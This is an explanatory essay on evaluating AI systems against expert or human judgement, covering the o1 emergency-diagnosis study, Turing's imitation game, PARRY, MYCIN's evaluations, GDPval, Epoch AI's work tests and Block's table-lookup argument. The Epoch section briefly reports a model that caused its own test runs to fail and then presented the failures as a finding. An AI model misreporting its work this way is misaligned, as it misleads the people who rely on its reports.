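# Judging AI systems by whether they reproduce trained human or expert judgement

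## What it means to judge a machine by expert judgement

One way to judge an AI system is to give it the same cases as trained people. Under the expert-match criterion, the system succeeds if its judgements match theirs or an expert consensus. Researchers have applied this criterion to programs that diagnose illness, mark essays and answer moral questions. In many of these fields, expert opinion is the best answer key available. Critics reply that a system can reach the same answer as an expert in a completely different way, and that the experts may be wrong.

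*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. Two experienced physicians and o1, a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text) that OpenAI released in 2024, were given the same text from the records of 76 emergency patients. Each wrote a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of up to five illnesses that might explain the patient's condition, for each of three points in the patient's stay: triage, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is; the emergency physician's examination; and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. At triage, 67.1% of o1's lists contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it, compared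 with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By admission the gap had narrowed, to 81.6% compared with 78.9% and 69.7%.

### Four choices in every test

The result of a test of this kind depends on the tester's choice of reference panel, cases, method of comparing answers and pass mark.

The reference panel is the group of trained people whose judgements serve as the standard. In the Boston study these were the two graders, and the physicians who competed with o1 were only a baseline. According to *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, each grader read the patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and wrote down a final diagnosis. The two then settled their disagreements in person. Their diagnosis became the reference standard, the answer that counts as correct for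 a case. It rested partly on expert opinion and partly on what later happened to the patient. The same two people then scored every list against it, and in the published study they gave the same score only 54% of the time.

The cases tested limit how far a result generalizes. In this study, the patients came from one hospital, and both the model and the physicians worked from text alone. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to write second opinions, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient.

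Graders scored each list of diagnoses from zero to five, and a score of four or five counted as a success. A stricter rule can make the success rate much lower. In another part of the study, which used 143 published teaching cases, a preview version of o1 included the correct diagnosis in its list in 78.3% of cases but put it first in only 52%.

A pass mark is the level at which a system counts as successful. Brodeur and colleagues did not state one in the main text of their article. They compared o1's scores with those of two physicians and found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission. In practice, then, o1 had to do at least as well as these two physicians, whose scores differed by about nine percentage points at two of the three stages.

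### Three forms of test

An agreement test counts how often the system gives the same answer as the reference panel. If dermatologists have labelled a hundred photographs of moles, the score is the number of labels the program reproduces. In a blind rating, experts rate the quality of answers from people and from the machine without knowing which is which. In an indistinguishability test, judges try to identify the machine's answers rather than rate their quality, and the system passes if they cannot tell which are which.

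The Boston study was a blind rating that included a small indistinguishability test, in which the graders also tried to guess the source of each list. One grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%. o1 deserves little credit for these rates, because the researchers had reduced every answer to a plain list of disease names and spelled out the abbreviations to hide differences in style. Even so, the first grader correctly named the source of 15.2% of the lists. If the first grader's two figures are shares of the same total, that grader rarely guessed but was almost always right.

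A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a program names a rare disease that the whole panel missed. It loses a point in an agreement test because its answer differs from the panel's. In a blind rating it may gain one, if the raters recognise that its answer is better. In an indistinguishability test, the same answer could reveal that it came from a machine, since no doctor on the panel would have thought of it. A program that copied a mediocre doctor, mistakes included, might pass the indistinguishability test but receive low marks in the blind rating.

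### From the imitation game to the expert judge

The indistinguishability test goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, whose *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) began with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in typed messages. The man tries to mislead the interrogator about which of them is the woman, while she tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the woman as often. He offered this as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss.

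Writers often quote a different pass mark, under which a machine succeeds if interrogators identify it no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of conversation. That figure comes from Turing's prediction about computers some fifty years ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes the prediction from the test, and treats the conversation length and the percentage as settings that a tester can adjust.

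In most later versions, the interrogator simply decides which of two partners is human. Language models now do well at this. In the best-known result, summarised in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games. The model had been instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that it did not pass reliably without those instructions. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) notes that another three-player experiment had a contrasting outcome, and that models passed by a narrower margin when the games ran for fifteen minutes instead of five.

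Turing had an "average interrogator" in mind, a person with no special training. The choice of judge affects the result. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an experiment in which programs imitated a particular person's messages. The imitations did far better with strangers than with people who knew that person.

The use of trained judges began with PARRY, a program that Kenneth Colby's group at Stanford wrote to simulate a paranoid patient. PARRY searched each typed sentence for signs of hostility or goodwill, adjusted three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust, and picked a reply from prepared lists. In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) first tested it with blind ratings. Eight psychiatrists interviewed real patients and PARRY by teletype, without knowing that any interviewee was a program, and scored how paranoid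 each one seemed. Another 33 psychiatrists scored the transcripts. Of the 35 judges whose final scores for PARRY and the patient differed, 15 rated PARRY as more paranoid and 20 rated the patient as more paranoid.

For the next experiment, described in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists, told them that one of each pair came from a computer, and asked which one. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Psychiatrists might not know how programs behave, so Colby and Hilf also tried 100 computer scientists; 67 replied and 32 were right. Both groups did about as well as chance. But with only 41 replies, the psychiatrists' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 66%. The judges could also only read the transcripts, and the psychiatrists who had conducted the interviews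 had no reason to probe for a machine. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if expert judges did the interviewing themselves.

A year later, the same researchers showed how little this result meant. In *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, Colby and Hilf (1973) asked more psychiatrists to score the transcripts on twelve clinical traits. PARRY differed significantly from the patients on seven. For example, the psychiatrists rated PARRY as understanding less of what the interviewer said, and as angrier and more suspicious but less deluded. Colby and Hilf also built a version that gave PARRY's replies at random, whatever the interviewer typed. Of 69 psychiatrists, 34 identified it correctly, which is again no better than chance. Irrelevant answers are weak evidence of a machine when the other speaker is a psychiatric patient. The random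 version did differ from the patients in the trait ratings, scoring well above them on thought disorder and bizarreness. Colby and Hilf concluded that asking "which one is the machine?" is too coarse a test to be much help in improving a program.

Edward Feigenbaum proposed a version of Turing's test in which the human player and the judge are both experts. He was a computer scientist at Stanford who had spent decades on expert systems, programs that apply a large store of specialist knowledge, such as the medical program MYCIN. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (2003) described a contest in three fields of science, engineering or medicine. In each field, a member of the US National Academies judges a computer and another member from the same field, posing problems and asking for explanations and theories as one would with a colleague. The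 computer meets the challenge if the judge cannot reliably pick it out in at least one of the three fields. It does not have to handle everyday conversation, and the players may keep to the jargon of their discipline.

Feigenbaum reported no trial of the test, but he noted that a machine much better than the experts would be easy to spot, because it would offer sound theories that no human had yet reached. Such a machine would fail the test because it surpassed the best people.

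A medical experiment from 2025 resembles the proposal, although its judges read finished texts and could not ask questions. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read 62 diagnostic discussions, half written by expert physicians in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and half by an AI system, CaBot. They identified the source correctly in only 26% of trials and rated CaBot's texts higher for quality. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so the low score suggests that the physicians noticed a difference but mistook the machine for the doctor. The same applies to GPT-4.5's score of 73%. Both systems fooled their judges, as Turing's game requires, but neither was strictly indistinguishable from a person.

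### Behaviour, process and understanding

Every test described so far assesses only what the system does. Feigenbaum described the judgement as "about behavior not mechanism". This outlook is called behaviourism, a term with two senses. As a rule of method, it means studying only how a system responds to what it is given. As a claim about minds, it means that thinking or understanding consists only in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in the right ways.

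A person can judge a program by its output without accepting that a successful imitation explains what it imitates. Colby's group tested PARRY purely by its replies, yet insisted that imitating paranoia successfully was not the same as explaining it. Before they would call PARRY an explanation, they wanted further evidence, for instance that a treatment which changed the program also worked on patients.

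Scholars dispute whether Turing held the stronger view. Since the early 1950s, many readers have taken the imitation game as a behaviourist definition of thinking. Yet Turing granted that a machine might think, but so differently from a person that it would fail the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claimed only that success is good reason to consider a machine intelligent. Another interpretation draws on a 1948 report, in which Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. On this interpretation, intelligence depends partly on the observer's response, somewhat as beauty does, and the game measures that response.

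The dispute affects what we can conclude when a system passes a test. We might conclude that it performs as well as trained people, or that it understands the matter, or reasons about it, as they do. The first conclusion is about performance, which means giving suitable outputs. The second is about competence, the capacity to give those outputs for the relevant reasons. Whether a system is competent depends on its process, the internal steps by which it gets from an input to an output.

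The Boston figures are good evidence of performance on a narrow task, but hardly any evidence of how the diagnoses were reached, because the graders saw five disease names with all the reasoning removed. Inferring equal understanding from equal performance requires a further premise. Behaviourism, as a claim about minds, would supply it, but philosophers including Ned Block and John Searle have argued that even faultless conversation does not settle whether the speaker understands. A more modest premise is that nothing could answer a wide range of unforeseen questions well without something like understanding. That premise has some force when a judge may ask anything and demand reasons, as in Feigenbaum's contest, but none when the judge reads a fixed transcript, because psychiatrists reading such transcripts failed to detect a program that replied at random.

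People who accept all these distinctions still disagree about which standard a machine should meet. Some think it should agree with experts, because trained judgement is the best available measure of a good answer. Others think the process matters, because a system that reaches the expert's answer for bad reasons does not understand the case and may go wrong on the next one. Still others think correctness matters more than either, because a machine that matches experts will repeat their mistakes.

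## The case for using experts as the standard

People who want to judge AI systems by their agreement with experts argue that much skilled work has no better measure, and that a system meant for such work should be tested in the same way as a person who applies to do it. They can hold this view without believing that experts are always right.

### Fields with no other answer key

Much professional work can't be checked against a clear outcome, as a chess program can by whether it wins or a rain forecast by whether it rains. No later event will show whether a lesson plan was the right one, and a verdict is little evidence of the quality of the losing lawyer's brief.

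Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It asked the doctor about the patient, applied rules drawn from specialists' experience and recommended drugs, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. The team decided against using laboratory findings or patients' recovery or death as its main reference standard, even though having such results makes medicine look easier to evaluate.

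The team explained its choice in *The Problem of Evaluation* (1984), a chapter in the book about the project edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe. Suppose MYCIN recommends drugs against the four bacteria most likely to be responsible, and the laboratory then finds a fifth, so rare that the experts on the case had not expected it either. The team saw no sense in which MYCIN would have been wrong. The patient's outcome is also an unreliable guide, since some patients die despite the best treatment and others recover despite poor treatment. The team therefore counted MYCIN's advice as correct if it matched the experts' advice, even if both later turned out to be wrong.

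Using experts as the standard makes sense if the aim is to judge a decision by what the doctor could know when making it. A doctor who must treat meningitis tonight can't wait for next week's laboratory report. A panel of experts given the same facts as the doctor can judge whether the choice was sensible, whereas the report shows only whether it happened to work.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), which reports the project's last study, shows how an outcome can mislead. In ten cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, the hospital doctors who had treated the patients covered every treatable germ, but they did so by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. A score that counted only missed germs would give these doctors full marks, and would also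 reward a program for recommending every drug at once. Specialists also weigh the side effects of needless drugs and the risk of causing a further infection.

The MYCIN team also had a practical reason, which it explained by comparing the program to a blood test. A blood test that reliably predicts the result of a liver biopsy can spare patients the biopsy. Similarly, a program whose advice is as good as a specialist's can help a hospital that has no specialist to call, so the hospital most needs to know whether the program agrees with specialists.

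The argument is weaker when a later result measures the decision well. For example, if a biopsy can show whether a mole was cancerous, a panel's opinion of the photograph is only a substitute for the biopsy.

### The evidence we accept from people

Examiners license doctors and lawyers based on their answers and supervised work, and employers promote people for what they produce. Neither can directly observe a candidate's reasoning. Proponents argue that if this evidence is good enough for judging a person, anyone who rejects it for a machine should explain why.

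The MYCIN team also suggested that where a profession already tests its members' decisions rigorously, the same test can serve as a benchmark for a program, and the profession will find the result credible because it already trusts the method. The team added that such testing is rare, and that people usually recognise experts by their training, years of experience, publications and recommendations from clients. A program that has been through a blind trial has therefore undergone a stricter test than most of the experts it is compared with.

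But an examiner also relies on background knowledge. A medical student who answers hard questions well has almost certainly mastered the easy ones, because of how people learn medicine. Nobody can assume the same of a program. Supporters of the criterion can reply that this is a reason to test machines on more cases, including easy ones, rather than to use a different kind of test.

Alan Turing had argued along similar lines in the 1950 article that introduced the imitation game. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions that it felt. Turing answered that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the same is true of another person. Instead of arguing about this, he wrote, people usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".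 We credit one another with thought because of what we say and do, and Turing saw no good ground for denying thought to a machine that behaved as well.

Turing meant his game to be demanding. He compared it to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a student who has written a sonnet why the first line has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and then why not "a winter's day", which would scan. A machine that could keep up such a conversation would give the kind of evidence of understanding that we accept from a student.

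One reply is that, besides seeing how other people behave, we know that they have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, and we don't know either of these things about a machine. This reply weakens Turing's argument for machine thought, but it barely weakens the expert-match criterion, because a hospital can find out whether MYCIN prescribes as well as its specialists without deciding whether MYCIN thinks.

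Judging by results also makes blind rating possible, so neither a famous name nor a prejudice against computers affects the marks. Raters couldn't be blinded if they were comparing a doctor's training with a program's code, because they would see which was which.

For the same reason, the test favours no particular design. MYCIN used rules that people wrote, while a language model learns from text. A tester who insisted on humanlike steps would have to reject an unfamiliar method even if its advice were better. MYCIN's designers did not try to simulate human problem solving in any formal way, although they noted a growing view that programs might have to attend more closely to experts' methods to reach expert level.

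### Three evaluations of MYCIN

By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of bacteremia, an infection of the blood, through MYCIN, and the specialists on the project were increasingly impressed. The team did not want to rely on the specialists' praise, because critics had faulted many AI and medical computing projects for that. Shortliffe asked five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious disease division to review the program's advice on 15 patients. Each ran one case through MYCIN and then read printouts of the other 14.

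The reviewers' approval came to just under 75%. The MYCIN team found this encouraging but too low for an expert program. It wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before doctors used MYCIN on patients. But nobody knew what score a good doctor would have received. The reviewers knew they were marking a computer, and they seemed to hold it to a stricter standard than they would a colleague. They also complained that they couldn't get a feel for the patient from a printout. All of them worked where the program had been developed, so critics wondered whether doctors elsewhere, with different prescribing habits and patterns of drug resistance, would agree with them.

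For the second study, in the mid-1970s, the team recruited ten reviewers, five of them from outside Stanford, and sent them the patients' charts instead of the printouts. The team had improved MYCIN's knowledge of bacteremia considerably since the first study, but approval was again about 75%. These reviewers also knew that the advice came from a computer, and one doubted that it had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". The team began to suspect that 75% was close to the most that anyone could score, because the experts disagreed so much among themselves.

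The third study tested this suspicion by marking doctors and MYCIN together. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten meningitis patients from a county hospital. The cases were deliberately difficult and varied, with no more than three viral infections and at least one viral, one bacterial, one fungal and one tuberculous infection. Yu and colleagues summarised each case in detail up to the point of treatment and gave the summaries to MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student. The human participants could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

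The reference panel consisted of eight specialists from other institutions who had all published on the management of meningitis. They received the ten prescriptions for each case in random order and in a standard format, and they did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. Each specialist first wrote down their own treatment, then marked every prescription as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. The panel made 800 ratings across the ten cases.

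| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases approved by a majority (of 10) | Cases with a treatable germ left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
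| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The specialists accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty members, three of whom had published enough on meningitis to qualify for the panel themselves. MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings out of 80, too small to show that the program was better. Still, a demanding panel that did not know the source of each prescription found MYCIN's advice about as acceptable as that of Stanford's own specialists. MYCIN's prescriptions also covered every treatable germ, as did those of three of the five faculty members.

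These figures change the meaning of the earlier result, in which a majority of reviewers approved MYCIN's advice in about 75% of cases across the first two studies. By the same majority rule, MYCIN won approval in 70% of cases in the third study, and the faculty members in only 30% to 50%. (The team's later chapter puts the faculty's best ratings at 70% to 80%, higher than any figure in the published results.) The 90% target set for MYCIN was higher than any of these faculty scores, although the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the third study used a different disease and deliberately hard cases.

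Yu and colleagues used only ten patients' cases because the specialists had limited time. They concluded that MYCIN compared favourably with infectious disease experts in choosing drugs for meningitis, but left open whether doctors would accept the program and whether patients would do better with it.

### How often the specialists agreed

MYCIN failed to win majority approval in three cases. In one of them, no prescription could have satisfied all eight specialists, so a perfect score was out of reach. The patient had meningococcal meningitis, a bacterial infection, and MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four of the specialists had also chosen penicillin alone. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

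In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, examined how common such splits were. On average, two specialists agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, no more than five of the eight specialists gave the same verdict. Letsinger looked for a cause that the team could correct for, such as a few confusing cases, some unusually strict raters or rival schools of thought, but none explained much of the disagreement. Carelessness played a small part. In 37 of the 800 ratings a specialist was inconsistent, for example by rejecting a treatment identical to their own, though some may have been objecting to the dose, which the instructions had told them to ignore.

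This kind of disagreement makes it harder to tell good prescribers from poor ones. If specialists agreed with one another only about half the time, nearly every prescription would get about four votes out of eight, and experts and beginners would have similar totals. A program could then look "as good as the experts" only because the panel could not tell anyone apart. The MYCIN panel could recognise large differences in skill, since it gave the student 30%, the resident 45% and most of the faculty more than 55%, but a gap of a few points meant little.

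Letsinger also scored the specialists themselves. When a specialist's own recommendation matched one of the ten prescriptions, as 71 of the 80 did, it was scored using the other seven specialists' ratings of that prescription. The specialists averaged 70%, compared with 58.5% for the ten prescribers, and half of the specialists outscored every prescriber, including MYCIN. So MYCIN came first partly because of who the other nine prescribers were. The specialists may have had an unfair advantage, though. They were supposed to choose a treatment before turning the page to the list of ten, but nothing prevented them from looking ahead, and the list could have reminded them of a good option.

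Supporters of the criterion see these results as a reason to include human competitors in the test. Without them, the team would have kept measuring MYCIN against the assumption that an expert would get 90% approval. Testers can use the level of agreement among trained people, often called the human ceiling, to judge how high a score can reasonably go.

### The same design in 44 occupations

OpenAI applied much the same design to office work in *GDPval*, a collection of tasks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From these they selected 44 occupations, including nursing, law and film editing, that have high total wages and consist mostly of work on a computer. Workers in these occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

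People who do these jobs, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files to consult, and the finished product the professional delivered, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals reviewed each task at least three times to check that it was realistic.

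For the main experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues used 220 of the tasks and seven models. Professionals from the relevant occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. Graders judged the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Since ties count in the model's favour, a model as good as the professionals would score somewhat more than 50%. In the paper's cost analysis, the win rate of OpenAI's own models rose quickly, from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, released in 2025.

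The blinding was weaker than in the MYCIN study. The researchers removed the models' names from the files but left style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so an attentive grader could have guessed where a file came from.

The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. That is higher than the MYCIN panel's 59%, although the tasks and questions differ too much for a direct comparison. An automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate the human graders agreed with them 66% of the time. To see how serious GPT-5's losses were, the researchers showed a sample of them to other experts. In 23% of these second ratings, the expert preferred the model's work. In about 29%, the expert judged it unfit for use, including about 3% where the expert judged it catastrophic, meaning harmful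 or dangerously wrong. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but not as good as the human's. A win rate doesn't show these differences, because a dangerous answer and one slightly worse than the human's both count as losses.

Appearance affected the results too. Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and check them for visual faults, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Professionals and clients care about presentation, but its effect on the overall score means that the score doesn't measure professional judgement alone.

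Patwardhan and colleagues claim that the best models are approaching experts in the quality of their finished work. They do not claim that the models understand law or nursing as a lawyer or a nurse does, and the graders could not have judged that because they saw only the finished work.

Even as a measure of performance, GDPval covers only part of a job. Its requests spell out what the professional needs to know, and they involve no conversation with a client or colleague. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, leaving out hints such as where to find data in the files. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar collections. They expected higher scores to accompany real usefulness, but concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that a machine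 could take over a whole profession.

The Remote Labor Index, one of the other two collections, also compares a machine's work with a paid professional's, but on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. A project counts as automated if human evaluators judge the machine's version at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system automated 2.5% of the projects when the index first appeared, and that Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8%. The later score is still far below the 47.6% that an older model reached on GDPval. Both tests use a professional's work as the standard, so a figure like "as good as a professional in half of comparisons" means little without a description of the tasks.

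### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested AI on tasks from its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the approach, which was to pick tasks that people at an organisation do regularly, see how well AI does them, and repeat the exercise as AI improves. In an early version, the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own job to AI, and it failed every task.

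A larger round followed in October 2026, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the results against a rubric listing the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% meant Epoch would be content to leave the task to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

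In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warned against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation. The models may have satisfied the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of test runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

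Hong (2026) tested six models in the November round and reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None met the standard for employees on any task, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's combined index of many benchmarks.

These results do not contradict GDPval's, because a model can win a GDPval comparison by beating one professional's attempt even if a manager would have sent both back. Epoch set a fixed standard, and its tasks required the models to find the relevant background themselves. But Epoch is a single small organisation that marks by its own rules. The first MYCIN study had a similar weakness, since all its reviewers came from Stanford. A fixed standard can also be too high, as the MYCIN team's 90% target showed. A pass mark of 100% is a fair test of a machine only if human employees usually reach it.

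Epoch already uses the criterion to decide which work to automate. It dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

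## The case that the process matters

Many philosophers accept that answers alone can show how well a program performs, but deny that any number of good answers can prove intelligence or understanding. They support this by describing imaginary machines that answer as well as a person does but, in their view, do not think.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block defended psychologism, his name for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond identically in every situation they did or could face, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all. By "intelligent" Block meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

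Before attacking the behaviourist view of intelligence, Block tried to give it the best definition he could. If intelligence meant fooling a judge in Turing's imitation game, it would depend on how gullible the judge was. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and replying with a stock question, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and assumed for the sake of argument that someone could define a "sensible" reply in purely behavioural terms. He also replaced actual performance with capacity, because a paralysed person, or a clever one pretending to be stupid, is intelligent without giving sensible replies. On the improved definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

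Block then described a machine that fits this definition. A large team of programmers starts with a list of every series of sentences that two people could type to each other in an hour, which is finite because English has a finite number of words. They keep only the conversations in which the second party's replies make sense, and record these on tape. To stay consistent, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

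Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything, but it only matches sentences and copies out the next line. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, the programmer who thought of the pun deserves the credit. Since a person and this machine could give the same replies to the same remarks, the difference in their intelligence must lie in how they produce those replies.

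Block thought that if programmers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to the parents. He did not require a machine to work as people do to be intelligent. If we traded with Martians and enjoyed their films, then discovered that their minds worked on quite different principles from ours, he thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that they were not intelligent. His argument excludes one kind of process but leaves open how many others would qualify. He said that the table machine lacked "richness" of information processing, but admitted that he could not say much about what this richness was.

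One objection is that Block had simply changed the meaning of "intelligent", a word we normally apply on the basis of what people do. He answered with a story in which Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Spectators think he is a genius until they learn his method. So ordinary usage already allows us to withdraw a judgement based on performance when we learn how the performance was produced.

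### The size of the table

Block worked out roughly how many conversations the tape would have to hold. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block assumed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives 10¹⁵ to the power of 100, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

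A smaller version of the machine stores a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point, so only the interrogator's possible sentences multiply the number of entries. The figures below use Block's 10¹⁵ sentences, allow 100 bits for each 20-word reply, and assume a store that holds a trillion bits per cubic centimetre.

| Sentences typed by the interrogator | Replies to store | Space needed |
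|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | About 100 litres |
| 2 | 10³⁰ | About 100,000 cubic kilometres |
| 3 | 10⁴⁵ | About 70 times the volume of the Sun |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | More replies than there are atoms in the observable universe |
| 50 (one hour) | 10⁷⁵⁰ | |

Even these figures are too low, because an interrogator may also type nonsense and the machine must have an answer ready for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, calculated that the table for 50 exchanges would have about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries.

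Block replied that his machine needed only to be logically possible. Behaviourists had tried to define intelligence, and a single counterexample refutes a definition, even if it would be impractical to build. Similarly, we could reject a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive without having a better one.

He also doubted that the machine was physically impossible. If matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head. Real people also misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a fairly small tree combined with tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most of them.

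### Dennett, McDermott and Ben-Yami

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to Block at a conference in 1978 by proposing to amend the definition. A system would be intelligent if it could reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which the work multiplies with every added step. The table machine fails this condition. But Block pointed out that the condition concerns what happens inside the system, so anyone who adopts it has already accepted psychologism. The amendment is also hard to state. Some version of the table machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because nobody has shown that human brains avoid it.

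Dennett's better argument, in *Can Machines Think?* (1985), needs no definition of intelligence. He maintained that Turing wanted a test so demanding that nothing could pass it without being able to do many other intelligent things. He compared it to judging whether a city is great by checking whether a visitor can, on a randomly chosen day, hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and watch a professional sports match. A city that offers all three will almost certainly offer much else, though these three things are not what make it great. A small town could cheat by hiring an orchestra and borrowing a painting, but the expense would be absurd. Block's table is a cheat of this kind, and it would be larger than the Sun by the third sentence of a conversation.

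Dennett's argument is about real systems and real tests, so the logical possibility of the table does not weaken it. The argument does depend on how demanding the test is.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, set conditions on Block's thought experiment. The table must be exhaustive rather than a vaguely imagined set of tricks, and its makers may not be sentient beings who act out every possible response. McDermott suggested instead that if scientists ever wrote a program that accurately modelled a human mind, another program could automatically convert it into a table that gave the same replies. Anyone who credited the original program with thought would then need a reason to deny it to the table.

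Block held that even a table produced by a cosmic accident would be unintelligent, because its processing is so elementary. At this point the two sides simply have different intuitions about whether looking up answers can count as intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open, since the table machine does process information, if very inefficiently.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed with Block that the machine is not intelligent but rejected his explanation. He argued that the machine is unintelligent because of a flaw in its linguistic behaviour, and that its internal processes are irrelevant. Following Wittgenstein, he wrote that as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside". On this view, the example supports a version of behaviourism.

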